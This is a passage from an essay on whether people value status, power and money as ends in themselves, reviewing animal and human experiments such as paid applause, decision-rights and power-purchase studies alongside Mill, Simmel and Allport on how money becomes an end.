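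The forum is the hardest case for fixed cues. Members may know one another for years only as names beside text, and some still work hard for a reputation. Byrnes argues that a taste for approval begins with people in the same room and spreads to similar situations, such as a grateful reply on a screen. Some brain research supports a link between liking a good reputation and spending time online. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, people saw words that they believed others had used to describe them. A region of the brain's reward system responded to gains in both their own and other people's reputations, and the difference between these responses predicted their social media use. But the same would be true if they wanted standing or influence rather than approval.

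Cannell's best example is levelling up a character in a video game. The player makes quick and obvious gains in what they can do, and Cannell calls video games "superstimuli" for empowerment, much as sweets are for the taste for sugar. Defining empowerment as control over what an agent perceives creates a similar problem, because the agent can do very well by standing in front of a mirror, where every movement changes the view. This is one reason later researchers count effects on the world instead. A player who gains great control over a tiny artificial world may be making the same mistake.

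A defender of Tyre's view could say that the player wants rank among players. This may sometimes be true, but a defender could explain any choice this way. If a man spends the evening with friends, the defender can say he is raising his standing among them, and if he works late, that he is seeking a promotion. A theory that explains both choices afterwards can't predict which he will make. Or the player may simply enjoy the game, in which case his playing is not evidence about status.

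Byrnes describes a more informative episode with a video game. An eight-year-old begged an adult to watch him defeat the game's most powerful opponent. The adult said he didn't care, but gave in and watched, then said again that he didn't care. The boy beamed and thanked him. Byrnes thinks people tend to assume that others feel what they themselves would feel in the same situation, until experience corrects them. On this view, the boy would have loved to watch, so he enjoyed being watched as if the adult had loved it. It is hard to see what standing or influence he gained from someone who had twice said he didn't care. The episode favours Byrnes's account over those of Tyre and Cannell, though it is only one anecdote, and the boy may not have believed the adult.

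Byrnes argues against Tyre with the example of a boy called Bob, who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of becoming a film star. An observer can call both desires status-seeking, but Byrnes doubts that any single idea in Bob's brain, spoken or unspoken, connects them. Instead, imagining either future could trigger the same inborn response. Tyre replies that people seek prestige in such varied settings that a single concept linked to their planning is the more likely explanation.

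If fame as an actor ended Bob's interest in the table, that would not settle whether he wants status as such. A large meal likewise removes the desire for both bread and meat, even in someone who has never thought of them as one kind of thing. A better test would be to offer Bob high rank among people he does not like or admire. Byrnes expects approval to matter mainly when it comes from friends and idols, which is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore the tastes of forty-year-olds. If Bob wants status as such, the forty-year-olds' esteem should tempt him too, provided it carries status in his society.

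Chatbots are another test case. Byrnes has suggested that people may become addicted to flattering digital friends, which makes sense if praise from a machine can trigger a reaction that first developed with human beings. Someone who wanted actual standing should lose interest on learning that the chatbot praises everyone. But enjoying the praise would count against Tyre only if the person fully believed it was empty. Many people would probably take it as at least a weak sign that their work was good and that others would admire it.

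### What the experiments can separate

Much of the experimental evidence is about recognizing rank rather than wanting it. In *Big and Mighty*, Thomsen and colleagues (2011) reported five studies with 144 infants, who watched animated figures of different sizes get in each other's way as they tried to cross a stage in opposite directions. Infants look longer at events they don't expect. In these studies, infants aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large figure gave way than when the small one did, but eight-month-olds did not.

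Before they can talk about rank, infants expect the larger party to win, even if they have not seen the two figures compete. This fits both an inborn cue and Tyre's suggestion that people are born ready to learn what rank is. But the eight-month-olds' failure could reflect either learning or later maturation, and a year of being picked up and moved by much larger people could teach a child that size wins. The study did not test which figure the infants would like to be, so it cannot distinguish between the four accounts of what people want.

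Monkeys will give up juice to look at the faces of high-ranking monkeys. Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005), in *Monkeys Pay Per View*, tested four adult male rhesus macaques, which earned about 80% of their daily fluid in the experiment. Each monkey chose between two squares on a screen by moving its eyes. One square brought juice, and the other brought juice and a brief picture. The experimenters varied the amounts of juice until the monkey chose the two squares equally often, which showed how much juice the picture was worth to it.

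The monkeys gave up juice to see the faces of high-ranking monkeys or the hindquarters of females, and needed extra juice to look at low-ranking faces. The difference in value was about 10% of the average amount of juice. All four monkeys, two high-ranking and two low-ranking, showed this pattern, and it appeared again with new pictures. The pictures' brightness, contrast, size and redness did not predict their value, nor did the faces' gaze direction or expression.

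These results make it unlikely that the monkeys were simply reacting to gaze or expression, but Deaner and colleagues could not rule out some other facial feature that goes with rank. They thought the monkeys probably relied on knowledge of social relationships, which would fit any of the accounts that involve learning. Once a picture appeared, the monkeys looked no longer at high-ranking faces than at low-ranking ones, perhaps because staring is a threat among macaques. The monkeys seem to have wanted information about powerful neighbours more than the pleasure of gazing at them. A monkey can want to watch a dangerous superior without wanting his position, and rank among macaques is a matter of dominance rather than prestige.

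Studies of the human brain come closer to the desire for respect. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people while they received money or learned that they had a good reputation. Both rewards activated overlapping areas of the striatum, a region deep in the brain central to reward. But each area on a scan contains many neurons, and separate groups might respond to praise and to money. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, therefore reanalysed the data, comparing the detailed activity patterns within these areas. They found evidence of a shared code in several parts of the striatum, including the left caudate nucleus.

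The overlap is partial. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* reports that all the rewards tested activated the upper striatum while people waited for them, but that money and social rewards produced different patterns of activity when people received them.

Praise activates the brain's reward system, but this doesn't show that people are born wanting a good reputation. Money activates it too, and no one is born wanting banknotes. A response in the striatum shows that the brain treats something as rewarding, but not whether this was inherited or learned. Approval could be an inborn reward, as Byrnes believes, or it could have gained its value by bringing influence, as Cannell believes. The scans would look much the same in either case, or if Tyre were right.

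Byrnes and Cannell disagree most strongly about how much is inborn. Byrnes doubts that a young animal could work out what will give it control later. Lock picks are useful in a city but not on a mountain, and a baby doesn't know where it will end up. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is of no immediate use to either. Cannell replies that the drive works with whatever estimates the infant can make, and that bats and humans move differently mostly because their arms are shaped differently.

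Byrnes also argues from heredity, believing that differences in how much people care about status depend partly on genes but have little to do with intelligence. This would be surprising if status were only a useful means that people learn to value. Cannell answers that genes could adjust a general learner, for example by making one child more curious and another more interested in control, which would change how much each came to care about status.

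*Serotonin Transporter Genotype Modulates Social Reward and Punishment in Rhesus Macaques* shows how hard it is to decide between them. It describes the same juice experiment with two monkeys that had one pair of variants of a gene and two that had another. The value the monkeys placed on different kinds of picture varied with their genes (p = 0.035). The gene affects serotonin, a chemical messenger used throughout the brain, so it could act on a general setting as easily as on a specific interest in rank. With only two animals of each type, the result may also reflect ordinary differences between individuals.

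Research on mice gives Byrnes some indirect support. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where we would expect complexity if selection had built many specialized drives. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and prompt the animal to seek company. Cannell's short list of drives has no obvious place for loneliness, unless company is another thing mice learn to value for the control it brings. But a mouse could want company without caring what other mice think of it, so these circuits are not direct evidence of a drive for status.

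## Experiments on whether status and power are wanted for their own sake

Brain scans of people, and experiments in which monkeys give up juice to see the faces of high-ranking monkeys, show that praise and rank matter but not why. A more direct test is to remove any later benefits of status and see whether people still give up money for it. Someone who wants status only for those benefits should stop paying, provided she understands that there won't be any.

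Everyday life rarely provides this test. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, repeat a story from the psychologists Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif about a company whose vice presidents had identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. When one of them got a two-pen set, every vice president had three pens within four days. Since nobody needs three pens on a desk, they may have wanted rank itself, but a vice president might also reasonably have worried that colleagues would read a smaller set as a sign that he was on the way out. To exclude reasons like this, experimenters need a setting in which rank brings no other benefit.

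### Paying for applause

*Status as a Valued Resource* (Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, 1999) describes a card game played by 80 University of Pennsylvania students in groups of four. Each player started with 30 cards and sent some of them to the experimenter, who mixed the group's cards together and drew one. The owner of that card won the first round and entered a lottery. The experimenter took the cards the winner had kept, added blank ones to make 30, and drew again. The winner received $20 if the card drawn was not blank, so each card the winner had sent in the first round lowered the chance of getting the money.

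Forty-four of the students played the game without applause. The other 36 learned at the start that the experimenter would publicly announce the first-round winner and encourage the rest of the group to congratulate the winner with applause. The applause brought no money, and the players separated after the game. On average, students sent 16.09 cards without applause and 17.72 with it.

The cost of those cards can be worked out. A player who sends *x* cards, while the other three send *S* between them, wins on average

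20 × *x*/(*x* + *S*) × (30 − *x*)/30 dollars.

The first fraction is the chance of reaching the lottery, and the second is the chance of winning it. Sending one more card raises the first and lowers the second. When all four players send the same number, the two effects balance if

4(30 − 2*x*) = 30 − *x*,

which gives *x* = 90/7, or about 12.9 cards. This is the equilibrium for players who care only about their average winnings, because if the others send 12.9 cards, nobody gains by sending more or fewer. If everyone sends *x* cards, each player has one chance in four of reaching the lottery and wins (30 − *x*)/6 dollars on average.

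The same method gives a rough idea of how much the students valued winning the first round. If winning it is worth *V* dollars to a player, whatever happens in the lottery, the equilibrium becomes *x* = 9(20 + *V*)/14.

| | Cards sent | Average winnings per player | Value of *V* that would explain the cards sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 12.86 | $2.86 | $0 |
| Without applause | 16.09 | $2.32 | $5.03 |
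| With applause | 17.72 | $2.05 | $7.56 |

By this estimate, applause made winning the first round worth about $2.50 more, though the extra cards cost each student only about 27 cents in average winnings. The students seem to have understood the choice they were making. In a questionnaire after the game, 42% of those who played with applause described a trade-off between money and recognition from their peers. One explained, "If you pass, you get the applause and might also get the cash".

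Huberman and colleagues conclude that people pursue status as an end in itself, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Their averages and spreads imply that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if applause had no effect. Even without applause, students sent 3.2 more cards than the equilibrium number, twice the increase that applause produced. Huberman and colleagues suggest that winning carries some status even when nobody claps, but the students may just have enjoyed winning or thought too little about the lottery. They could also have taken the announcement as a hint that the first round was the one to win. Undergraduates at one university might also expect to meet again, even if the experimenters thought the result would not affect the students' lives.

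Only the men responded to applause. They sent an average of 16.68 cards without it and 19.70 with it, while the women sent 15.31 and 15.25. Of the five men who won the first round with applause, three said it was nice, and none complained. Of the four women who won, one commented positively and another wrote that she had been a bit embarrassed. Huberman and colleagues could not tell whether women cared less about status or just disliked receiving it this way. If public applause embarrasses someone, her response to it is a poor measure of how much she wants respect.

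Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) published a later version under the same title, with participants from five national cultures. Subrealism's *status as valued resource* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, lists four of them as Hong Kong, Turkey, the US and Germany. People in all five cultures gave up some money for status, but the effect varied a great deal. It was stronger in cultures that scored higher on Hofstede's power distance index, which measures how far people accept unequal power. With only five cultures, other national differences could have produced the same pattern. The 2004 version describes the difference between men and women as preliminary.

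### Status and well-being

Choices over a few cents' worth of cards in an hour-long game could reflect a passing whim. Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields to see whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive. They counted a motive as fundamental only if satisfying it affects long-term well-being, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it does not derive from another motive, and it appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

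Anderson and colleagues turned these criteria into nine predictions. People with high status should be happier and healthier and have higher self-esteem than people with low status. People should monitor who ranks where, work to gain status, prefer groups that give it to them, and react strongly when they might lose it. The effects of status should remain after controlling for belonging, meaning how much others like and accept a person. The desire for status should also hold across different kinds of people. They concluded that the evidence supported all nine predictions.

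Some of the best evidence concerns happiness. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status in the group was one standard deviation higher tended to be about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Cheerful people may win more admiration, so this does not show that status causes happiness. But when business students graduated and joined new groups at work, those whose status rose became happier and those whose status fell became less happy. In another study, people who imagined meeting someone much less respected than themselves then reported greater well-being than people who imagined meeting someone much more respected. In a survey of over 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than meeting any other need measured.

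The most important criterion here is that a fundamental motive must not derive from another. Some psychologists had argued that people want status only because they want others to accept them, so Anderson and colleagues focused on this explanation. They cite an experiment in which people received made-up reports of how many members of their group had nominated them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. Both numbers affected their self-esteem, and the effect of the leadership votes remained after controlling for how accepted they felt. This is good evidence that respect matters to people as more than a sign of being liked.

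But the review does not test whether people want respect for the goods it brings. Anderson and colleagues count privileged access to scarce resources as part of deference, so a person with high status will usually have such goods. Several of the health studies in the review controlled for income, education and occupation, and low status in one's community was still associated with worse health, so money probably does not explain the whole link. But those controls miss many benefits of respect, such as help in a crisis or influence over group decisions.

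A desire for money could easily pass a test that controlled only for belonging, but this would not show that people want money for its own sake. Anderson and colleagues remark that the rewards of high status in present-day societies would lead people to pursue it even without an evolutionary explanation. Their review therefore supports the claim that people everywhere care a great deal about respect, but leaves open whether they want it as a means or as an end.

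### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have used more elaborate experiments to study the desire for power, because power is harder to separate from its uses. A manager who refuses to delegate may love being in charge, or may think her subordinate will do the job badly. To tell these motives apart, experimenters must know how good an outcome she expects from delegating and from keeping control.

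Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) tested whether people value the right to decide for its own sake in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In their experiment at the University of Zurich, a "principal" began with the right to run a project and could pass it to an "agent". Whoever had the right chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. They also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. More effort cost more points.

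In one of the ten games, the principal earned 220 points if her preferred version succeeded, 190 if the agent's did, and 100 if the project failed. An effort of 60 cost 36 points, and an effort of 40 cost 16. A principal who kept the right and cared only about average earnings did best with an effort of 60, which gave her

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points.

If she passed the right to an agent who chose his own favourite version and an effort of 40, she bore no cost and earned

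0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points.

Each principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the right, without knowing what effort he had already chosen. If his effort was at least that high, he got the right, and otherwise she kept it. It was in her interest to name the effort at which she had no preference between keeping the right and handing it over, since a higher minimum would sometimes leave her with a right she would rather have given away. If she cared only about average earnings, she should have named 40. A principal who insisted on 60 would turn down outcomes worth up to 154 points on average to keep a right worth 136, so she would value control at 18 points, or about one Swiss franc.

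A principal might have been reluctant to delegate because of unusual feelings about risk or the agent's earnings, rather than because she valued the right to decide. To test this, Bartling and colleagues added a second part to the experiment, in which they converted each principal's choices into two gambles with payoffs for herself and another participant. One gamble matched what would happen if she kept the right, and the other matched the worst outcome she had been willing to accept from delegating. They presented the gambles to her without mentioning the project or any right to decide.

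For each gamble, the principal named the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place. A computer then picked a payment at random, and she received it if it was at least as large as the one she had named. Otherwise, she played the gamble. Naming her true minimum was the best strategy, because the figure she named determined only whether she got the payment, not its size.

Principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7% more on average than the gambles they faced when they kept control. They would have valued the two equally if they had cared only about outcomes, so they had been accepting worse gambles to keep control. Of the 69 principals, 83% showed this pattern on average and 16% showed the reverse. The difference appeared in all ten games and roughly doubled when the stakes doubled, which suggests that people were not just paying a small fixed sum for the fun of deciding. A simpler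 measure, which compared average earnings instead of the principals' own valuations, gave a difference of 7.1%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

Bartling and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. People who hated losses more did not value control more. Few principals seem to have thought they could influence chance, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. Spite towards an agent who offered too little effort would have made the difference largest when the principal had asked for little, but the opposite was true. The principals also seem to have understood the game, since their minimum demands varied across the games much as the theory predicted.

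Outside the laboratory, it is harder to be sure that control is the motive. Bartling and colleagues mention the proposed merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham in 1998, which failed because their top executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired. This looks like a costly desire for control, but the executives also had jobs, pay and reputations to protect.

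The principals may have wanted to direct the project, or they may have disliked having their earnings depend on someone else's decisions. An accountant could likewise want to run her department to direct her colleagues or to avoid being directed herself. Bartling and colleagues leave this question open, though one of their results counts against a taste for imposing one's will. Principals valued the right to decide more when their interests were closer to the agent's, whereas someone who enjoyed prevailing over others should have valued it most when their interests conflicted. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision when it also benefits the other person.

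Other experiments suggest that people like to rely on themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler found that people too often let their earnings depend on their own quiz answers rather than someone else's. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, count this experiment and one by Neri and Rommeswinkel among several that isolated the value people place on controlling their own earnings without interference. They regard this as a strong motive, but fundamentally different from the desire to influence other people.

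### Power over other people

To study the desire for influence over others, Gomez-Martinez and Herz had people make decisions that affected only strangers' earnings. They recruited 1,800 people online in the US, the UK, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. In the first part, each participant chose ten times between two ways of paying two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other stranger an amount that changed from round to round. The researchers were looking for the amount at which the participant found both options equally good. For example, someone might find 3,000 and 1,400 as good as 2,000 each.

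In the second part, the participant could either choose between these two equally good options for two new strangers or let someone else choose. The price of choosing changed from round to round and was sometimes negative, so that the participant earned a bonus for choosing. The decision was private and did not otherwise affect the participant's pay. Since the options were equally good, someone who cared only about results should not have paid to choose.

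The method found a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. Those who wanted the power would give up 8.2% of their 2,000 points for it on average, and those who disliked it would give up 4.7% to avoid it. Across everyone, the average net amount people would pay for the power was 50 points, worth about four pence.

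Some participants chose inconsistently in the first part, so the two options may not have been equally good to them, which would inflate the apparent value of power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz therefore repeated their analyses with the 1,005 people whose first-part choices were fully consistent. Careless answers in the second part are a lesser problem. They should have led about as many people to pay to avoid power as to have it, whereas more than twice as many paid to have it. But most participants did not pay for power, which is not what one would expect if everyone had a strong desire to control others for its own sake. A weaker or more selective desire could still be widespread, since deciding the pay of two strangers on a website is very different from leading a group.

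People who paid more for power also cared less about equality when they divided money between strangers. They were more supportive of strong leaders and army rule, and scored higher on a questionnaire about accepting dominance between groups. Men and women did not differ in how much they would pay for power. This makes it less likely that the applause experiment reflected a general sex difference in the desire for rank, though power and applause are different things.

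In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) used a different method to separate wanting power from wanting to use it. In a game with real money, two students each started with $12.30, and one could spend up to $2 for the right to change the other's earnings. The more she spent, the more she could change them. For example, if each dollar bought a range of $2 in either direction, a student who spent a dollar could raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $2. If she then raised them by only $1.50, which would have cost 75 cents, she had paid 25 cents for options she did not use. The design followed an earlier experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman, in which people could pay a fixed fee to set another person's earnings. Gidseg let buyers choose how much to spend, which showed when they bought more power than they needed.

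The 193 students in Gidseg's experiment regularly bought options they didn't use. They left an average of 24% of their range unused, and 13% even in rounds when they could move their partner's earnings either way. Many also spent money on power in a version where it changed only their partner's points, which were worthless. Gidseg then offered them a plain choice between the outcome they had bought and one in which both players kept $12.30. Students who had bought power more than once usually chose the equal outcome, so the outcome they had bought was not what had made them pay.

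Of the 193 students, 28% raised their partner's earnings at least once and never lowered them, 10% did the reverse, 37% did both, and 24% bought power no more than once. Students who only raised their partner's earnings bought about as much power over worthless points as over money. But those who played for money first bought 45 cents' less range in the points game, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who only lowered their partner's earnings, if they had played for money first, lost much of their interest in power when it affected only points, so they seem to have wanted it partly to do harm.

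The group that both raised and lowered earnings left the most options unused. Gidseg takes this as the clearest sign that they valued power itself, but it could also reflect curiosity or boredom. Some students will buy power if an hour-long session gives them nothing else to do. Those motives are harder to rule out than confusion, which is unlikely because Gidseg first tested the students' comprehension and unused options did not become less common in later rounds.

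In some of Gidseg's groups, the partner later saw exactly what the power-holder had done, while in others the partner learned only that someone had influenced their earnings. This had no detectable effect on how much power students bought or what they did with it. The result contrasts with the card game, where the groups differed only in whether other people would know. Perhaps people want respect from those around them and care much less about whether a stranger knows they had power over him. Gidseg's estimates are imprecise, however, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of recognition.

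### Habit, drive or desire for standing

People in all these experiments paid for something that was of no use to them. Someone who pays for useless applause may want status for its own sake, but there are other possible explanations, such as habit. Winning, being praised and keeping control of one's affairs are usually useful in ordinary life, and a student who has learned this over twenty years may not reconsider it for an hour in a laboratory.

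Alternatively, a drive may be responding to its usual cue, as the taste for sugar responds to sweets. Someone with such a drive still wants something for its own sake, but it is the applause rather than the respect that usually comes with it.

A habit or a drive explains behavior in the card game better than a desire for standing does. A randomly drawn card determined who won the first round, so the applause mostly rewarded luck and a willingness to spend cards, and it gave nobody a reputation for skill or generosity.

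A better experiment would run over several weeks and vary the applause in ways that affect the three motives differently. Some players would repeatedly win real applause from new strangers they would never meet again. Others could pay for a recording of applause that they knew would play for every winner. A third group could pay to have an honest account of something they had done well sent to other people after they left, and would never hear the response.

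| What the player can pay for | Habit | Drive that responds to applause | Desire for standing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applause that never leads to anything, week after week | Spending falls | Spending continues | Spending continues if the applause shows real respect |
| A recording that plays for every winner | Spending falls | Some spending continues | No spending |
| Respect that the player will never see | Spending falls | Little or no spending | Spending continues |

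A habit of seeking applause should weaken once applause stops bringing the rewards it used to bring. A dog that has learned to run to the sound of a tin opener will eventually stop if the food never comes, but it will still like meat. The researchers would also need a version of the experiment in which respect was useful, such as one where the other players later chose a partner for a paid task. If players paid for respect only in that version, they would be treating it as a means to something else.

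The predictions in the table partly overlap. If Byrnes is right that imagining someone's approval produces a weaker form of the pleasure of receiving it, then a person with only a drive for approval might pay a little for respect she will never see. A recording might also fail to trigger the drive because the player knows no one is behind it. The experiment would still be informative if players spent heavily on unseen respect and nothing on the recording, or the other way round.

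Existing experiments provide little evidence on whether people stop paying for power with practice. Gidseg found no sign that students bought less power as the rounds went on, which is some evidence that they weren't buying it out of habit. But the students played only eleven rounds of each game in about an hour, which is little time to unlearn a habit formed over many years.

Even a desire that passed these tests could have come from either selection or experience, since teachers and parents had praised and graded these students from early childhood. Comparing identical with fraternal twins could show how much genes contribute to differences in what people will pay for applause. But a twin study would not detect a desire that everyone inherited equally, because it would cause no differences between people.

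## How money becomes an end in itself within one lifetime

Experience probably explains more of the desire for money than of the desire for status, because money is so new. The first coins appeared in Lydia about 2,600 years ago, which is roughly a hundred generations, and many peoples began to use coins only in the last few centuries. Tooby and Cosmides think that complex adaptations mostly reflect conditions that lasted for tens of thousands of generations. People may have inherited a liking for having plenty, since food stores and useful possessions are older than coins, but they can't have inherited an interest in banknotes or bank balances. A man who began by saving for a house and thirty years later cannot bear to spend anything must have become attached to money during those years.

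### Mill and Simmel

In *Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that something people first want as a means can become, by association, "part of the end". He was defending his claim that people desire only happiness as an end against the objection that some people desire virtue for its own sake. His plainest example was money, which is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and has its worth in what it will buy. Yet people often want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desire for the things it buys fades.

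Mill thought that power and fame also become ends in this way, but that they, unlike money, seem to bring some immediate pleasure by their nature. He was writing before anyone had an evolutionary theory of motives, but his remark fits the possibility that people inherit a taste for status and have to learn a taste for money.

Money can hardly be a part of anyone's happiness, as Mill's wording has it, because a coin is not an ingredient of a feeling. But his psychological claim requires only that someone can enjoy having money, and suffer when parting with it, whatever the money might have bought. Association doesn't always make us want things, though. People associate umbrellas with staying dry, for example, but don't hoard them.

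In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel suggested why money is unlike any other tool. Other tools serve limited purposes, while money suits almost any purpose, including those its owner has not thought of yet. An owner who spends it gives up all these possibilities for a single thing. Simmel's miser enjoys the power that money gives him, which he would lose by spending it. Simmel added that anything we buy may disappoint us, but money has no qualities apart from its amount, so it cannot surprise us.

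Simmel's miser resembles someone pursuing Cannell's empowerment, because each extra banknote increases the number of things he could bring about. This makes it harder to tell whether he wants money for its own sake. He might be saving to keep his options open, which is sensible, but never think he has enough of them.

### Allport's functional autonomy

In the 1930s many psychologists traced every adult motive to a few instincts or to the needs of infancy. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He called this independence functional autonomy.

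Several of his examples come from working life. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living and years later, as a wealthy banker, still longs for the sea. A good workman cannot do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money. A businessman who has been financially secure for years ruins his health, and sometimes loses his fortune, for the sake of his plans. A miser may have learned thrift when he was desperately poor, and becomes more miserly after the poverty has ended.

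Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often performed it later when they were full. In another study, the experimenter made rats scratch by irritating their ears with collodion, a sticky solution. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still scratching a great deal, although their ears showed no irritation under a microscope. Industrial researchers had similarly found that workers who sped up for special incentives kept the faster pace after the incentives ended.

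Some of these cases have simpler explanations. The workman may care what other workmen think of him, and the businessman may feel less secure than he looks. Allport answered a more general objection from William McDougall, who traced human motives to instincts. McDougall asked why, if skills could turn into drives, people who have walked and dressed themselves for decades don't feel an ever stronger urge to do so. Allport conceded that a perfected skill usually doesn't motivate anyone. He argued that only unfinished skills do, and that interests such as science or art last because nobody ever completes them. Saving fits this description, since a saver can always save more. But being unfinished isn't enough to make a task motivating, since few people feel drawn to an unfinished tax return.

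The more serious problem is that "functional autonomy" describes a miser's thrift outlasting his poverty but doesn't explain why his thrift lasted when other people who grew up poor learned to enjoy spending. Allport's examples also range from stammering and phobias to a mother's love for a difficult child, and it would be surprising if one process produced them all.

### Learned rewards

One process that could make money attractive is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly leads to something an animal already likes. The best-known demonstration with tokens is John Wolfe's 1936 study of chimpanzees, which learned to put poker chips into a machine that released grapes. They then lifted a weighted handle to earn chips almost as readily as they did for food. They preferred chips that bought two grapes to chips that bought one, and took little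 interest in chips that bought nothing.

The chimpanzees must have learned to value poker chips, because their ancestors never encountered them. But their indifference to useless chips suggests that they still wanted the chips as a means to something else. A conditioned reward normally loses its appeal once it stops leading to anything. Allport noted that dogs stop salivating at a bell when food no longer follows it. Money rarely loses its appeal this way because people keep buying things with it, and even a miser buys food.

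The psychologist B. F. Skinner added a reason why people don't tire of money as they tire of grapes. Someone who has just eaten has little use for a token that buys only food, but money has accompanied food, warmth, entertainment and other people's attention, and its owner is likely to want at least one of these at any moment. Skinner thought that a reward associated with so many others could keep its force even when none of them followed, and mentioned the miser who would starve rather than part with his money.

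Learning may also explain why the form of money matters. Spiller and Ariely (2018) describe earlier research in which people valued the same sum differently depending on whether they saw it as one banknote or several. This is hard to explain if money is only a tool, but a learned reward could explain it, since people have different histories with large notes and small change. However, Spiller and Ariely point out that this research held the possible uses of the money constant and still assumed that its value depends on what it can buy.

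### Habits and the devaluation test

A person may also go on earning out of habit. In the early 1980s, the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Christopher Adams developed a test to tell a habit from an action aimed at a result. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever removed, the experimenters let the rat eat the pellets and give it an injection that makes it ill, repeating this until it refuses the pellets. Other rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they become ill as often but still like the pellets. Finally, each rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

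The last step must take place without pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing brings something nasty. Without pellets, it can only know to press less by combining two things it has already learned, that the lever brings pellets and that it no longer wants them. Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets did press less, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as often as rats that still liked the food.

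A well-trained rat therefore keeps working for food it no longer wants and would refuse to eat. This is a good model of a retired trader who still wakes at five to check the markets, but not of a miser, who likes having his money and would be distressed to lose it. Habit may explain a good deal of overwork, but that doesn't show that anyone wants money for its own sake.

The evidence on people is also less clear than the evidence on rats. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training. Buyalskaya (2021) used field data on everyday behaviour such as exercise and hand washing, and describes the studies as some of the first to test outside the laboratory whether people keep doing something after its reward has lost value.

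### When the means and the end merge

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, come closest to giving the explanation that Allport left out. They propose that an activity comes to feel like an end in itself when people perceive it and its goal as one thing, which they call means-ends fusion. Fusion is stronger when the activity and the goal have occurred together many times, their connection is unique, they seem similar, and the goal follows the activity quickly. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation*, add that such activities become more interesting and enjoyable.

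Money fits these conditions better if the miser's goal is to feel safe than if it is to buy things. Each deposit makes him feel safer at once, and perhaps nothing else he does has this effect, so saving and feeling safe could merge. A gambler or a salesman might come to enjoy winning money in the same way, without caring to keep any of it. Saving would never merge with a goal like a holiday, because a banknote does not resemble a holiday and money serves thousands of other goals too. Money has accompanied good things all our lives, but its link with any one of them is not unique, and some, like a pension, may be forty years away.

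Fusion must be fairly uncommon, or more people would enjoy saving. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, a recent study that uses the same theory, includes saving among the usual New Year's resolutions. It notes that many people give up their resolutions by mid-February, and investigates a lack of intrinsic motivation as a partial cause.

### Money as a drug

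Lea and Webley (2006) attributed part of money's appeal to inherited drives, without claiming that people inherit a taste for money itself. In their Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. In their Drug Theory, money also acts like nicotine, which is a strong incentive because it imitates the action of a natural reward without the gain in fitness that led people to evolve a desire for that reward. After reviewing the research on money, they concluded that the Tool Theory alone could not explain all the findings, but that the two theories together could. They suggested that money exploits two instincts, one for trading, which they derived from the tendency to help those who help us, and one for playing with objects.

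This might explain why people enjoy haggling or collecting coins. It fits hoarding less well, since a miser avoids trade and an electronic bank balance seems to offer nothing to play with. In a reply to Lea and Webley, Sanabria (2006) welcomed the distinction between drugs and tools but thought that conditioning explained the link between evolution and money more clearly than a direct appeal to instincts. The two views can be combined, since conditioning has to start from something already rewarding.

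The explanations do make different predictions. Imagine that a government cancels the notes hidden in a miser's mattress and offers nothing in exchange.

| Explanation of his saving | What he should then do |
|---|---|
| Money is only a tool | Lose interest on hearing the news |
| Learned reward | Feel some of the old pleasure, which fades as the notes go on buying nothing |
| Habit | Go on putting notes away for a time without enjoying it |
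| Saving has merged with feeling safe | Lose interest once the notes no longer make him feel safe |
| Money works as a drug | Go on enjoying whatever imitates the natural reward, such as handling the notes |

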